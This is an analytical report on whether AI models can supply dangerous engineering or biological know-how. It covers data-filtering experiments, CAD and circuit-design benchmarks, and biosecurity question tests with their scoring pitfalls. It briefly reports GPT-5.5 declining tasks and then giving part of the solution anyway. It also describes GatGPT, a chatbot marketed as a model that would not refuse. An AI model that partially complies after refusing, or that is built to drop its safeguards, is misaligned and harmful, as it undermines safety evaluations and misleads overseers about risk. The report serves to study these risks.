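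This is fairly good evidence against easy inference, but the unfiltered model was weak, scoring only 18 points above guessing on one version and 11 on the other, and a model with little knowledge of biology has little to infer from. The strict filter was also deliberately broad, so it must have removed much ordinary biology that used the listed terms, some of which could have held the clues. A narrower filter on a much stronger model would be a harder test for anyone who doubts the novelty claim.

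Rathi and Radford's experiment addresses part of the second reservation. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical text instead and tried to keep neighbouring subjects, especially biology. They also removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, so they could delete a medical sentence from a page and keep the rest. Their largest models (1.8 billion weights) scored around the level of guessing on two sets of medical exam questions when trained on the filtered text, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Their free-form answers to medical questions were correct about a tenth as often as without filtering.

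So a model could retain its knowledge of biology and still fail at medicine, a closely related subject. Larger models did not overcome this either. Rathi and Radford estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest models, it needed about one seven-thousandth of what the filtered model had used, and the gap had grown with each increase in size. If larger models were rapidly getting better at reconstructing a missing subject from related ones, one would expect the gap to shrink.

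Still, a model with 1.8 billion weights is tiny by commercial standards, and the trend could change in larger models. Medicine is also full of facts that nobody could deduce from biology, such as which drug did better in a trial. Some engineering problems may be different, because a person who knows the principles can often calculate the answer. These experiments removed and tested factual knowledge, so they give little information about whether a model could work out a design by calculation.

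### Putting the missing text in the prompt

Filtering is much less effective when a model can consult documents. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of 1,000 biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial with it. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the unfiltered model did well, and so did the filtered models, which had never learned the subject.

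Reading an answer off a page is an easy task, and the researchers point out that a person who can find the page can read it too, which suggests that the model adds little. This seems right for a single fact in a clear paragraph, but less obviously so for a long technical document full of unfamiliar terms, which a reader might need explained before they could use it. The experiment had no human participants, so it did not measure how much a model would help in either case.

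Leaving material out of a model's training text gives weak reassurance about any product with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Some developers do not yet filter for specific dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicate documents, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

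### Harmless neighbours and a chatbot for guns

The scenario raises the question of whether harmless instructional text makes a model better at dangerous answers, which neither the city task nor the filtering work quite tests. Kaunismaa and colleagues (January 2026) ran the closest direct test. They found that training on harmless material from a nearby field improved hazardous answers, while material from more distant fields, including general engineering, helped much less.

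One real product resembles the scenario. In September 2023 Defense Distributed, a company known for publishing files for printable guns, released a test version of GatGPT, a chatbot it advertised as tuned on firearms data. The company's head, Cody Wilson, discussed it on The Weekly Reload Podcast's *A New AI Promises to Help You Build a Gun* (2023), whose host had an early look at the product. There seems to be no published independent test of whether its answers were right or whether a non-expert could have used them.

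Even a very good score would have been weak evidence that GatGPT could produce anything new. Its tuning data concerned guns, and working firearm designs were already public, so the chatbot could have given a correct answer by recall. Wilson complained to The Weekly Reload Podcast that ChatGPT's owner kept it from discussing guns. He was objecting to its safeguards, and his product is best understood as an attempt to sell a model that would not refuse. He did not need the model to be able to invent anything.

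### What manuals alone could teach

Nobody seems to have trained a model only on assembly manuals and then asked it how to make a weapon, so the following is a judgement based on related evidence.

A model trained only on assembly manuals would probably write passable ones. It would put the back panel on before the doors, label fittings with letters and steps with numbers, and could combine familiar pieces into a cabinet that no company sells. It might infer a few unstated regularities, such as how the number of screws rises with the length of a panel. If asked for a weapon, it would most likely produce text laid out like an instruction sheet but with no sound content. Manuals show how parts attach, but they rarely explain why a part is the size it is or what would happen if it were made of something else, and a designer has to know both.

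A model trained only on furniture instructions would also have very little text to learn from. A million manuals of 2,000 tokens each, a generous figure invented for illustration, would total 2 billion tokens. That is less than 0.4% of the text O'Brien and colleagues used to train their models, which could still answer only about half the questions on the original hazardous-knowledge benchmark when training stopped. Almost nothing supports the version of the scenario in which furniture instructions alone turn into a weapon recipe.

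Adding the same manuals to a broadly trained commercial model is a different case, because that model has already been trained on many other texts and can often search for more. The manuals might make its instructions easier to follow, but any correct design would come from its earlier training or from a document it had looked up, and the model could probably have produced that design without the manuals.

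## Engineering tests: whether models can produce schematics

The filtering experiments tested whether models could manage without facts missing from their training data. Engineering leaves more room for calculation. Sceptics nevertheless claim that current models cannot synthesise schematics. Stewart's judgement of February 2024 was close to this, and was probably right at the time. Researchers have since tested models on brackets, door latches, alarm clocks and circuit boards, and the results support only a narrower claim.

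### The worry before language models

The opposite claim predates today's chatbots. In 2019 a group led by the Middlebury Institute of International Studies warned that 3-D printing and AI together could make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction in secret. Scientific American's *3-D Printers Could Help Spread Weapons of Mass Destruction* reported that part of the concern was generative design, in which a user states the requirements for a part and software proposes many shapes that meet them. General Motors had used it to replace an eight-piece seat-belt bracket with a single printed piece. One of the Middlebury researchers feared that software could replace design skills that had so far been a barrier to nuclear weapons.

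The reply was that engineers, not amateurs, had shaped the successes. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who had investigated printed small arms for the United Nations, said a printed weapon requires four things: a digital blueprint, a printer, a material, and human labour to finish what comes out. The designers of one of the first working printed handguns reached their blueprint largely by trial and error, over hundreds of iterations. The gun also needed careful assembly by hand, and even then it did not fire every time.

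A language model weakens one part of that reply because it accepts requests in ordinary words. The user no longer has to set up a design problem in specialist software, but still has to know what to ask for.

### Five things people call a schematic

A schematic, as defined earlier, fixes parts, dimensions and connections. People use the word for at least five kinds of output, and not all of them do that:

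- *A plausible picture*. An image generator can draw a bracket with arrows and labels, but nobody can take a reliable measurement from it. Failures at this, such as the faulty maps in the US government audit, are weak evidence about the other four.
- *A written parts list*. It names the components without settling how they fit together.
- *An editable CAD model*. CAD stands for computer-aided design. The model is an exact three-dimensional shape, and the rest of the part should adjust when someone changes one dimension.
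- *A circuit diagram*. It specifies which pin of which component connects to which. Software stores the same information as a list of connections called a netlist.
- *A checked design*. Somebody has simulated the part or circuit under realistic conditions, or has built it and tried it.

A good result on one kind of test can hide a bad result on another. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CivilCADBench* that a civil engineering file can print correctly but still be wrongly organised inside, which matters to the next person who edits it.

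### How a language model makes a part

A language model usually makes a CAD part by writing a program. Many systems use CadQuery, a library of commands for the programming language Python. This is a flat plate with two screw holes:

```
width, height, thickness = 30, 100, 4
plate = cq.Workplane("XY").box(width, height, thickness)
plate = plate.faces(">Z").workplane().pushPoints([(0, 35), (0, -35)]).hole(5)
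```

A geometry program then runs the commands, builds a block of 30 by 100 by 4 mm and cuts two 5 mm holes through it. If the model has misspelt a command, the run stops and the model receives an error message so it can correct the line and try again. More elaborate systems also return measurements, rendered views or simulation results.

The loop catches only the errors someone has set it up to detect. If the model typed 50 instead of 5 in the last line, the program would run without an error and leave only a stub of the plate's middle.

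Checking and revising a design does not necessarily improve the part each time. Zou, Shen and colleagues (*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2026) watched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, check and revise its own designs. It added missing features and moved misplaced components, but the error often went up and down between versions, and some repairs caused new faults.

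Mistakes can also arise before the system writes any code. According to *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026), most such systems treat the user's request as a fixed specification and correct only later errors. If a non-expert forgets to mention the load on a shelf, the system may produce a bracket that looks finished but wasn't designed for that load.

### A shelf bracket and the faults a check would miss

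In an example with invented but ordinary numbers, someone wants two steel brackets to hold a shelf 250 mm deep with 20 kg of books on it. Each bracket is a flat strip 30 mm wide bent into an L, with one leg screwed to the wall and the shelf resting on the other.

Each bracket carries 10 kg, a force of about 98 newtons. If the books are spread evenly, their weight acts halfway along the shelf, 125 mm from the wall, so the bending moment at the corner is $M = 98 \times 125 = 12{,}250$ newton-millimetres. The highest stress in a flat strip of width $b$ and thickness $t$ is

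$$\sigma = \frac{6M}{b\,t^2}$$

In a strip 3 mm thick, the stress is about 272 newtons per square millimetre. Ordinary mild steel starts to bend permanently at around 250, so the shelf would sag. At 4 mm the stress falls to about 153 and the bracket holds, though the two versions would look almost the same in a picture.

The 4 mm bracket is safe only under these assumptions. If the owner lines up all the books along the front edge, the moment doubles, the stress rises to about 306, and the steel bends. If he prints the same shape in a plastic a fifth as strong as steel, it fails even with the books spread evenly.

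A design can also fail because of its tolerances, the permitted errors in each dimension. A 5 mm hole for a 5 mm screw is correct on the screen, but drills and printers are never exact, so the screw may not go in. Even a sound part may be impossible to install because of the order of assembly. A diagonal brace would make the bracket much stiffer, but if it sits directly in front of the lower screw hole, no screwdriver can reach the screw.

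| Fault in the bracket | What would catch it | What could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt command | The geometry program's error message | Nothing, because the run stops |
| Brace ends 1 mm short of the wall leg | A check that all the pieces touch | A check that each piece is a valid solid |
| Screw holes 1 mm too far apart | Measuring the stated dimension | A score for overall similarity of shape |
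| Strip 3 mm thick instead of 4 mm | A load simulation with the right material | Any check of shape alone, if the request gave no thickness |
| Books along the front edge | A load simulation that includes this case | A load simulation with the books spread evenly |
| Brace blocks the screwdriver | Simulating the assembly, or trying it | Any check of the finished shape |
| Wall too soft to hold the screws | Someone who knows the wall | Every check on the bracket by itself |

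Real parts have the same faults. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) mentions a design that could score well for shape with its bolt holes a millimetre out of place, or with a frame member that buckles at a quarter of its rated load. Finite element analysis, which divides a part into small cells and calculates the stress in each, would find the weak member. Models can now set up some of these analyses too. In *MechFoundry* (2026), agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 50 objects, from furniture and toys to buildings. (An agent is a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself.)

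### Scores on parts and assemblies

The bracket has one or two pieces. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on designs with several, using 106 tasks such as chairs, tables and card holders. The model receives a description of the design and a graph of its components that specifies which ones connect, by what kind of joint, and with how much clearance. Software then checks whether the model's program runs, whether the solids are valid, and whether the right components connect in the right way. Another AI model then looks at engineering drawings of the result and judges whether the design would serve its purpose.

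| Model in the MUSE tests | Program runs | Valid geometry | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (history) | 36.8% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (history) | 46.2% | 23.6% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.4% | 66.0% | 34.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 89.6% | 57.5% |

GPT-4o could design almost none of the assemblies in these tasks, while Astra succeeds on more than half. Almost all of Astra's programs run, but four in ten of its designs have a fault that the geometry program does not report.

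The 57.5% is less impressive than it looks, partly because the graph in the request already specifies the pieces and how they join, which is a large part of designing a chair. A model also judged function from drawings, so a success means only that the chair looked sound to that model, without a physical test.

*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) contains 100 single-part tasks: 30 parts to create from text, 30 to create and then modify, and 40 to rebuild from engineering drawings. All three authors work for gNucleus AI, a CAD company. On 24 September 2026, the best of 13 systems was Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which scored 61.0% overall. It scored 84.7% on the drawing tasks but 39.7% on the create-and-modify tasks, where a competitor led with 44.4%.

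These scores are averages of partial credit, so a 61 does not mean that 61 of 100 parts were right. Only 15 of the 100 tasks got a perfect score from any system, and 30% of all attempts scored zero. Each system had one scored attempt per task, so luck affects the scores. Claude Fable 5.1 was nearly perfect on one frame-like plate with 86 specified dimensions, while Opus 5.5, the overall winner, got zero.

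The grading penalizes some faults that matter less to someone who only wants to make the part, so the benchmark may underrate models' ability to produce printable designs. A candidate must be built from proper CAD features that the checking software can measure, and a correct shape constructed another way can lose points. On a connector with 44 dimensions, two systems got every dimension right but scored only 0.42 because the software rated their geometry as a poor match. However, Chen and colleagues say their checks do not certify a part as ready to manufacture.

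Zou and colleagues took their cases from engineering practice and inspected the results more closely. They gave Astra 12 text descriptions. Six specified a shape, and the other six specified a function, which left the model to choose the design and dimensions. All 12 results met every listed requirement, and 11 were valid solids. But some designs had gaps between parts that should have joined, or a drive component that was attached to nothing and could not transmit motion. Apparently nobody had thought to list these connections as requirements, since an engineer would take them for granted.

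Astra took more than an hour and a half on average for the complex text cases. That is slow for an engineer waiting to make the next change, but it would hardly hinder a patient amateur.

All three studies grade the output against a reference design or a list of requirements, and none compares it with what engineers produce from the same request. The scores measure progress between models, but not how far the models are from a professional, or from a hobbyist who spends a weekend using a free CAD program.

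### Mechanisms that have to move

The best evidence against the flat claim comes from tests of whether a design works. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, wrote requests for 46 kinds of device, including clamps, winches, counters, alarm clocks and coin sorters. Each request describes what the device has to do and lets the model choose the mechanism, so an alarm clock may run on a falling weight or a spring. A physics simulator then operates the finished design, and a separate check tests for parts that pass through each other.

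Four models had one attempt at each task, with three hours of working time. Between them they solved 34 of the 46 tasks. The strongest model, Fable 5.1, solved only five of the 15 most complex tasks. All four did worst on tasks where the function depended on contact, such as catching, releasing and friction.

The number of solved tasks depended heavily on the help that the models received with testing:

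| What the model had to work with | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements only | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| A simulator and guidance on using it | 8 of 46 | 10 of 46 |
| Full set of tests, reporting only pass or fail | 0 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Full set of tests, with a diagnosis of each failure | 22 of 46 | 19 of 46 |

Astra's result of zero partly reflects unfinished work, because it submitted partial results early in some runs. The gap between 1 and 22 is much harder to dismiss, because the same model went from almost no working designs to nearly half when it had the right tests and a report of what had failed.

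The reports helped Fable fix a gripper that had passed a short test but failed when the simulator made it grip twice. The object tipped over after the first release, so the second grip closed on nothing and registered no force. The task required at least 10 newtons. Fable widened the pads and the support, and the second grip then reached 14.4 newtons. When Astra had a simulator but no ready-made tests, it tested two parts of an alarm clock separately and never ran the whole sequence of setting, ringing and stopping. In the clock it delivered, a wheel collided with the alarm lever.

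Zhang and colleagues also printed and assembled some of the designs, including a two-digit counter, a gravity timer and a machine that lifts a cup so that someone can take it. The paper gives no success rate for these selected examples, and most of its evidence comes from simulation. The simulator replaces some contacts with simpler equivalents, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the four competitors, set up the final tests for all four. Still, a model produced working mechanisms from descriptions of their function, so the claim that models "cannot synthesise schematics" is false for simple mechanical devices.

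A non-expert at home might not get the better figure. The researchers had written the functional tests for all 46 tasks in advance. Someone with an unusual request would have to rely on the model to write suitable tests, and might not notice if it left one out. They could test a shelf bracket by building it and putting weight on it. But when a trial is expensive or dangerous, or a failure gives no clue to its cause, they are closer to the position of the models that received only the requirements.

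### Circuits

A circuit has less room for error than a bracket, because one wrong connection can disable or destroy the whole board. *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) collected 300 circuit-board projects from open-source sites. Each model received the required functions and the component manufacturers' data sheets, and had to produce a complete netlist. Software checked the connections and then simulated the circuit.

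The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 77.7% of the connection checks and 67.9% of the simulation checks, but only 8.15% of its designs were correct as a whole. Small error rates can produce a gap like this. If a board has 50 connections and a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, the whole board will be right in under 8% of attempts. A high share of correct details is therefore poor evidence of a working circuit. The test dates from March 2026, and newer models have surpassed all the ones in it, so the 8.15% figure is out of date.

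Newer results are better but uneven. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests agents that must rebuild a circuit by experimenting with its pins. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.44 to 0.48 on the 18 tasks, while four other configurations barely scored. Only 12% to 15% of all attempts produced a full functional pass, depending on how much the agents were told about the circuit. The rate for the two leading models alone is probably higher.

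*PCBRouteAgent* (2026) covers routing, which means laying out the copper tracks for an already designed circuit. It reports boards free of rule violations in 94.9%, 100% and 40% of cases on three sets of real boards. An earlier agent built on GPT-5.4 scored 42% on the first set and 0% on the second. But a board can have every connection in place and still be wrong, for example when two tracks that should run as a matched pair do not. *PCBWorld* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the reliable way to finish a production board was still to have a human engineer work with the software.

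Some perfect scores mean very little. *AaLLM* (2026), which describes a system built specifically to design amplifiers, reports that 100% of the system's circuits were electrically valid for all 24 specifications. A circuit counted as valid if the simulation reached an answer and the gain in decibels was positive, meaning the circuit amplified at all. This is a sensible first filter, but an amplifier can pass it and still be useless for its intended purpose.

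Low scores can also mislead, because a model may work out the right circuit but make mistakes copying it into the netlist. *NetlistBench* (2026) points out that existing tests rarely separate these copying errors from a poor grasp of electronics. The distinction matters for any forecast, since copying errors are probably easier to fix.

### Reading drawings, following manuals and building the result

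Someone with a published drawing needs a model that can read it, and this is the ability that has improved fastest. On the 40 drawing tasks of Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 62.6% and its successor scored 84.7% with the same surrounding software. Zou and colleagues gave Astra eight sets of real drawings, and for six of them every part it produced was valid. A slightly wrong part may be usable alone but useless when it has to fit with others. Three of the eight sets described products with several parts, and only one of those products could be put together. In another the parts overlapped, and the third had missing structures and wrong dimensions.

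A drawing also contains information besides shape. *LED-BENCH* (2026) lists tolerances, materials and manufacturing requirements among the things a reader has to find and connect to the right object, sometimes from opposite ends of a large sheet. A model that reproduces the bracket's shape but misses a note about the grade of steel has lost the information that determines whether the bracket will hold.

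Models also have difficulty reading assembly manuals, the scenario's starting material. *CAPER* (Xi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models planning a robot's work from a manual may understand each action but still confuse the parts, or name parts that the manual does not support. Its remedy, tested on IKEA furniture, compares each step with the list of supplied parts. *AssemState* (2026) likewise describes reliable furniture assembly from start to finish as an open problem.

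Systems that write new instructions make other kinds of errors. The system in *Prompt-to-Parts* (2025) turns text into toy-brick models with manuals of up to 100 pages. Some of its designs were geometrically valid but impossible to build, with parts that floated free of the rest or occupied the same space. It also produced a screwdriver that looked right but couldn't turn a screw because its tip was blunt and rectangular.

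Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*, dealt with the first two problems and then built the resulting designs. Their system, BrickGPT, starts from a small language model with about a billion weights. When given a few examples but no further training, the model could write brick designs, but the bricks overlapped or hung in the air and the result did not match the request. The team fine-tuned it on more than 47,000 stable structures, each written as plain text with one line per brick giving its size and then its position.

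When someone requests, say, a chair, the model predicts one brick at a time. Software rejects any brick that does not exist in the set of eight types, lies outside the building area or collides with another. Once the design is complete, a second program calculates the forces on every brick. The structure stands if the forces and turning effects on each brick balance,

$$\sum_j F_i^j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \tau_i^j = 0$$

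and if no joint needs more friction than real bricks provide. Here $F_i^j$ is the $j$-th force on brick $i$ and $\tau_i^j$ its turning effect. If some bricks fail, the software removes them together with everything placed after them, and the model continues from there. The team does not run this calculation after every brick, because many sound structures are unstable while half finished.

People and robot arms both assembled the finished designs. So a language model can write instructions for a stable object that is not in its training set. But toy bricks avoid most of the difficulties of designing the shelf bracket. The manufacturer has already chosen the material and tolerances, every joint works the same way, and the only load is the weight of the bricks. The model also learned from thousands of examples of the same kind of object, and separate programs handled the physics. A model given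 furniture manuals and asked for something quite different would have neither advantage.

### Adapting a design and inventing one

The claim that models cannot produce schematics is out of date for single parts and simple mechanisms. But even the strongest models of autumn 2026 often fail to produce a complete and correct design, particularly when it has many parts or is a circuit, and they do much worse without tests supplied by someone else.

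Software now exists that accepts ordinary requests and proposes a working shape, so the first of Paoli's four requirements is easier to meet than it was in 2019. The benchmarks provide almost no evidence about the other three. Even with a better CAD file, someone still has to obtain the material and do the finishing, and the few printed prototypes came from research teams.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating adaptation and invention as the same task. A published design specifies the parts and how they work together, and it is already known to work, so the hardest problems are solved. Someone who adapts it changes dimensions within that arrangement and can compare the result with the original. An inventor has to choose the arrangement and find out what the requirements are, usually by watching early versions fail.

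*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes a clear case of adaptation, because the agent only changes the values of a design's existing parameters. It receives simulation results as text and proposes up to three candidates per round, and other software builds and tests each one. The agent can handle demanding objects, including a stent (a small tube that holds a blood vessel open), for which one simulation takes about two hours. The tasks in *MUSE* are also closer to adaptation, since the request includes the arrangement of the parts. The mechanisms of Zhang and colleagues, which include clamps and alarm clocks, come nearest to invention, but these are familiar devices, and a model's training data surely describes many of them.

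Web search may also help. When Zou and colleagues repeated four complex text cases without it, all four designs met the listed requirements but only two were valid solids, compared with 11 of 12 in the main test. Four cases are far too few to settle whether web search made the difference.

Adapting a design is easier than inventing one, but designs contain dependencies that nobody wrote down, so changing one feature can break another. Astra rebuilt 11 existing parts as editable models, and six were sound enough for the researchers to test by changing one dimension at a time. Of 60 changes, 52 worked. In one of the failures, making a housing deeper filled in its mounting holes. An engineer would notice this at once, but a non-expert might not notice until he tried to mount the housing.

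## Written tests of dangerous know-how and the thresholds tied to them

Nobody can safely test a model's advice about a weapon by following it, so developers mostly ask the model written questions and compare its answers with those of experts. The scores indicate whether the model is correct about individual pieces of know-how. Developers also rely on them to decide how much protection a model needs before release, so a misleading score can lead to a bad decision.

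### Four questions about a sponge cake

The simplest kind of test asks for a fact and offers several answers. A baking version might ask what baking powder does in a sponge cake:

- A. It gives off gas that makes the cake rise.
- B. It sweetens the cake.
- C. It browns the crust.
- D. It keeps the cake from going stale.

Someone who has never baked may know the answer from reading, and someone who knows nothing will be right a quarter of the time.

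*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a written test of 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers could not publish dangerous facts, so academics and consultants wrote questions about knowledge that comes just before the dangerous kind, lies close to it or forms one component of it. The researchers removed 122 biology questions that seemed too sensitive and kept them as a private test. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, which is decent evidence that the public set can stand in for more hazardous knowledge.

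Li and colleagues caution that a model may score high and still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps, though a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse.

A troubleshooting question describes something that went wrong and asks which of the listed explanations could account for it. For example, it might describe a sponge cake that rises well, then sinks in the middle, where it is still wet.

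1. The baker took it out of the oven too early.
2. She used too much baking powder.
3. She greased the tin with butter instead of oil.
4. She sifted the flour twice.
5. The oven runs cooler than its dial shows.

The right answer is 1, 2 and 5. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks questions of this kind about practical laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind it, chose methods that could serve good or bad ends and left out overtly hazardous material. Under the recommended scoring rule, a test-taker gets credit only for choosing every correct statement and no others:

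$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{S}_i = S_i\right]$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of correct statements for question $i$, $\hat{S}_i$ is the set the test-taker chose, and the bracket equals 1 if the two sets match and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would answer the cake question correctly one time in 32. Even an expert baker who spots only two of the three causes scores zero. This strict scoring partly explains why expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access. A model that outscores them is better at picking the exact set, but in the lab that may matter less than finding the most likely cause first.

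LAB-Bench tests laboratory reasoning more broadly, including finding papers, reading figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. In one part, ProtocolQA, the question-writer puts a mistake into a real laboratory procedure and describes the bad result. If the procedure were a cake recipe, the mistake could be an oven temperature of 80 °C instead of 180 °C, and the result a pale cake with a runny centre.

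Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) built *LABBench2*, a harder successor with more than 1,900 tasks, because models had nearly reached the maximum score on parts of the original test. Models now mostly write their own answers, and often have to find the relevant paper or file first. Their accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the corresponding parts of the old test, depending on the model and the kind of task. Much of their earlier success had therefore depended on being given the answer options and the right document. Neither version involves physical laboratory work.

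Finally, a test can ask for a long answer, such as instructions for a sponge cake that a first-time baker could follow. The grader has a list of points the answer must contain and mistakes it must not, such as advice to open the oven door after five minutes. SecureBio's World Class Biology has 96 questions of this kind, on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Experts write the grading criteria, but other AI models now often do the grading.

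### Recent scores

Two developers' reports show how these tests inform decisions about releasing a model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) assesses a model that Amazon sells as a service. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers Reflection's first open-weight model. SecureBio's April 2026 scores for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provide a comparison.

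| Test | Human comparison | Model scores |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | None given | Nova 2.0 Lite about 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | None given | Nova 2.0 Lite 71%, Beam 62.4%, GLM-5.3 78.2% |
| VCT, all questions | Virologists 22.1% | GPT-5.5 52.0% |
| VCT, questions without images | Virologists 21.1% | Beam 52%, GLM-5.2 56.4% |
| ProtocolQA | Strong experts 54%, on OpenAI's version | Nova 2.0 Lite 49% |
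| World Class Biology | Average PhD biologist below 14% | GPT-5.5 53.2%, Beam 37.9% |

The expert figure for ProtocolQA, from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), is the 80th percentile of expert scores. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the VCT. Nova scored 29% on the VCT, well below GPT-5.5 but above the virologists' average.

### Why a score can be too high

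Guessing inflates every four-option test. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{4s-1}{3}$$

By this formula, Beam's 62.4% in chemistry would mean that it answered about half the questions without guessing. Guesses are rarely random, though, so the true share may be lower.

The options in a multiple-choice question often reveal the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a soda can listed with styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could pick the can without seeing the question because it is the only drink. It could also infer that the question is about recycling, since the other three items are hard to dispose of, and pick the can for that reason. The second method requires some relevant knowledge, so answering correctly without the question isn't always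 cheating.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a test of whether a small Google model could answer WMDP's biology questions from the options alone. The researchers put the four options in all 24 possible orders and found 172 questions that the model got right every time. When they removed the question, the model still got 39 of the 172 right in all 24 orders and 72 right in at least 20. It also tended to choose "All of the above", which was correct most of the time. O'Brien and colleagues addressed the same weakness in their filtering experiments by removing guessable questions and hiding the options.

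Leaked questions have a similar effect. Anyone can download WMDP, so its questions may end up in a later model's training text. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 68%. Keeping a test private reduces this risk, but then outsiders cannot judge how good the questions are.

Long answers avoid most of these problems, but their scores depend heavily on the grader. Suppose cake instructions include every step on the grader's list but put ten minutes of hard beating after the flour instead of before it. The cake will be tough, and a grader who only checks that each step is present won't notice the mistake. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested an AI grader on written instructions for common laboratory procedures. They say the order of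 steps is one of the things that make grading criteria difficult to write, and they consider the grader's accuracy unproven.

Reflection used three models to grade answers on World Class Biology and counted an answer as correct if at least two marked it correct. The graders had an expert's explanation and a list of relevant errors, which should catch many fluent but wrong answers. However, all three graders were also among the 13 models tested, so each helped grade its own answers.

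### Why a score can be too low

A model that refuses a question normally scores zero on it, exactly as if it didn't know the answer. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the company's released models scored about 0% because they always refused. Testers therefore often report a second figure that leaves refusals out. If $a$ is the raw accuracy and $r$ the share of refusals, and every refusal counted as wrong, the corrected figure is

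$$a' = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

Correcting for refusals, which made up 4.9% of responses, raises Beam's score on World Class Biology only slightly, from 37.9% to 39.8%. The correction is much less reliable when refusals are common, because the questions a model does answer may be more innocent or easier, and its score on them may not hold for the whole test. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of a SecureBio test on dangerous human pathogens and did very well on the rest.

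SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then gave part of the solution anyway, so on several tasks its accuracy was higher than the share of attempts without a refusal. A tester who counted only refusals would have overestimated how well the safeguards worked.

Some failures come from how answers are formatted. Reflection's testers asked models to write their choices after a dollar sign that was only a placeholder. Several models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring software treated their answers as missing until the testers corrected for it.

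Weak prompting is harder to detect. Reflection let the models reason at length in its biology tests, but its chemistry test worked differently. The software took the formatted question and compared how probable the model found each of the letters A to D as the next thing to write:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \log p(\ell \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question with its options. The model wrote nothing before its choice was recorded. This is a standard procedure and it treats all models alike, but a reasoning model might well do better if it could work through the chemistry first, as it would for a user. Beam's 62.4% is therefore a doubtful measure of how much chemistry a user could get from it. It also shouldn't be set beside Nova's 71%, since Amazon reported the best result from three reasoning settings.

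An average score can also understate what a persistent user might get. On a computer-based biosecurity task, Beam averaged 27.9% but reached 51.6% when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each problem. The higher figure applies to a user who can recognise the best attempt, which a non-expert often can't do.

### When every model passes

Li and colleagues' reasoning implies that these tests are most useful when models fail. If a model scores lower than experts, and testers have ruled out refusals and poor prompting as the cause, it probably can't replace an expert's advice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says companies could rely on this argument until recently. Models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks, so the benchmarks alone can no longer rule out a risk.

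Passing a written test doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. If every new model outscores the experts, whether or not it would help a novice, a pass is no reason to change an estimate of the risk. Answering questions about an experiment is also different from performing one, and laboratory trials have measured that gap directly.

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models from late 2022 to April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each, and found that performance improved dramatically. Replacing the tests is expensive. METR estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Most such tests seem to last only months before a model beats the experts.

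A test can still be informative after its average score has stopped being useful. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk. A company that publishes only an overall average could therefore report a small improvement even though most of it came from these difficult tasks.

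An easier question format can also hide real differences between models and make a test seem obsolete too early. OpenAI first ran the VCT with a single correct choice per question, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested both under the stricter rule, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

### What STREAM asks developers to publish

That example comes from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, who compared three companies' reports with a published checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, had drawn up the checklist after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

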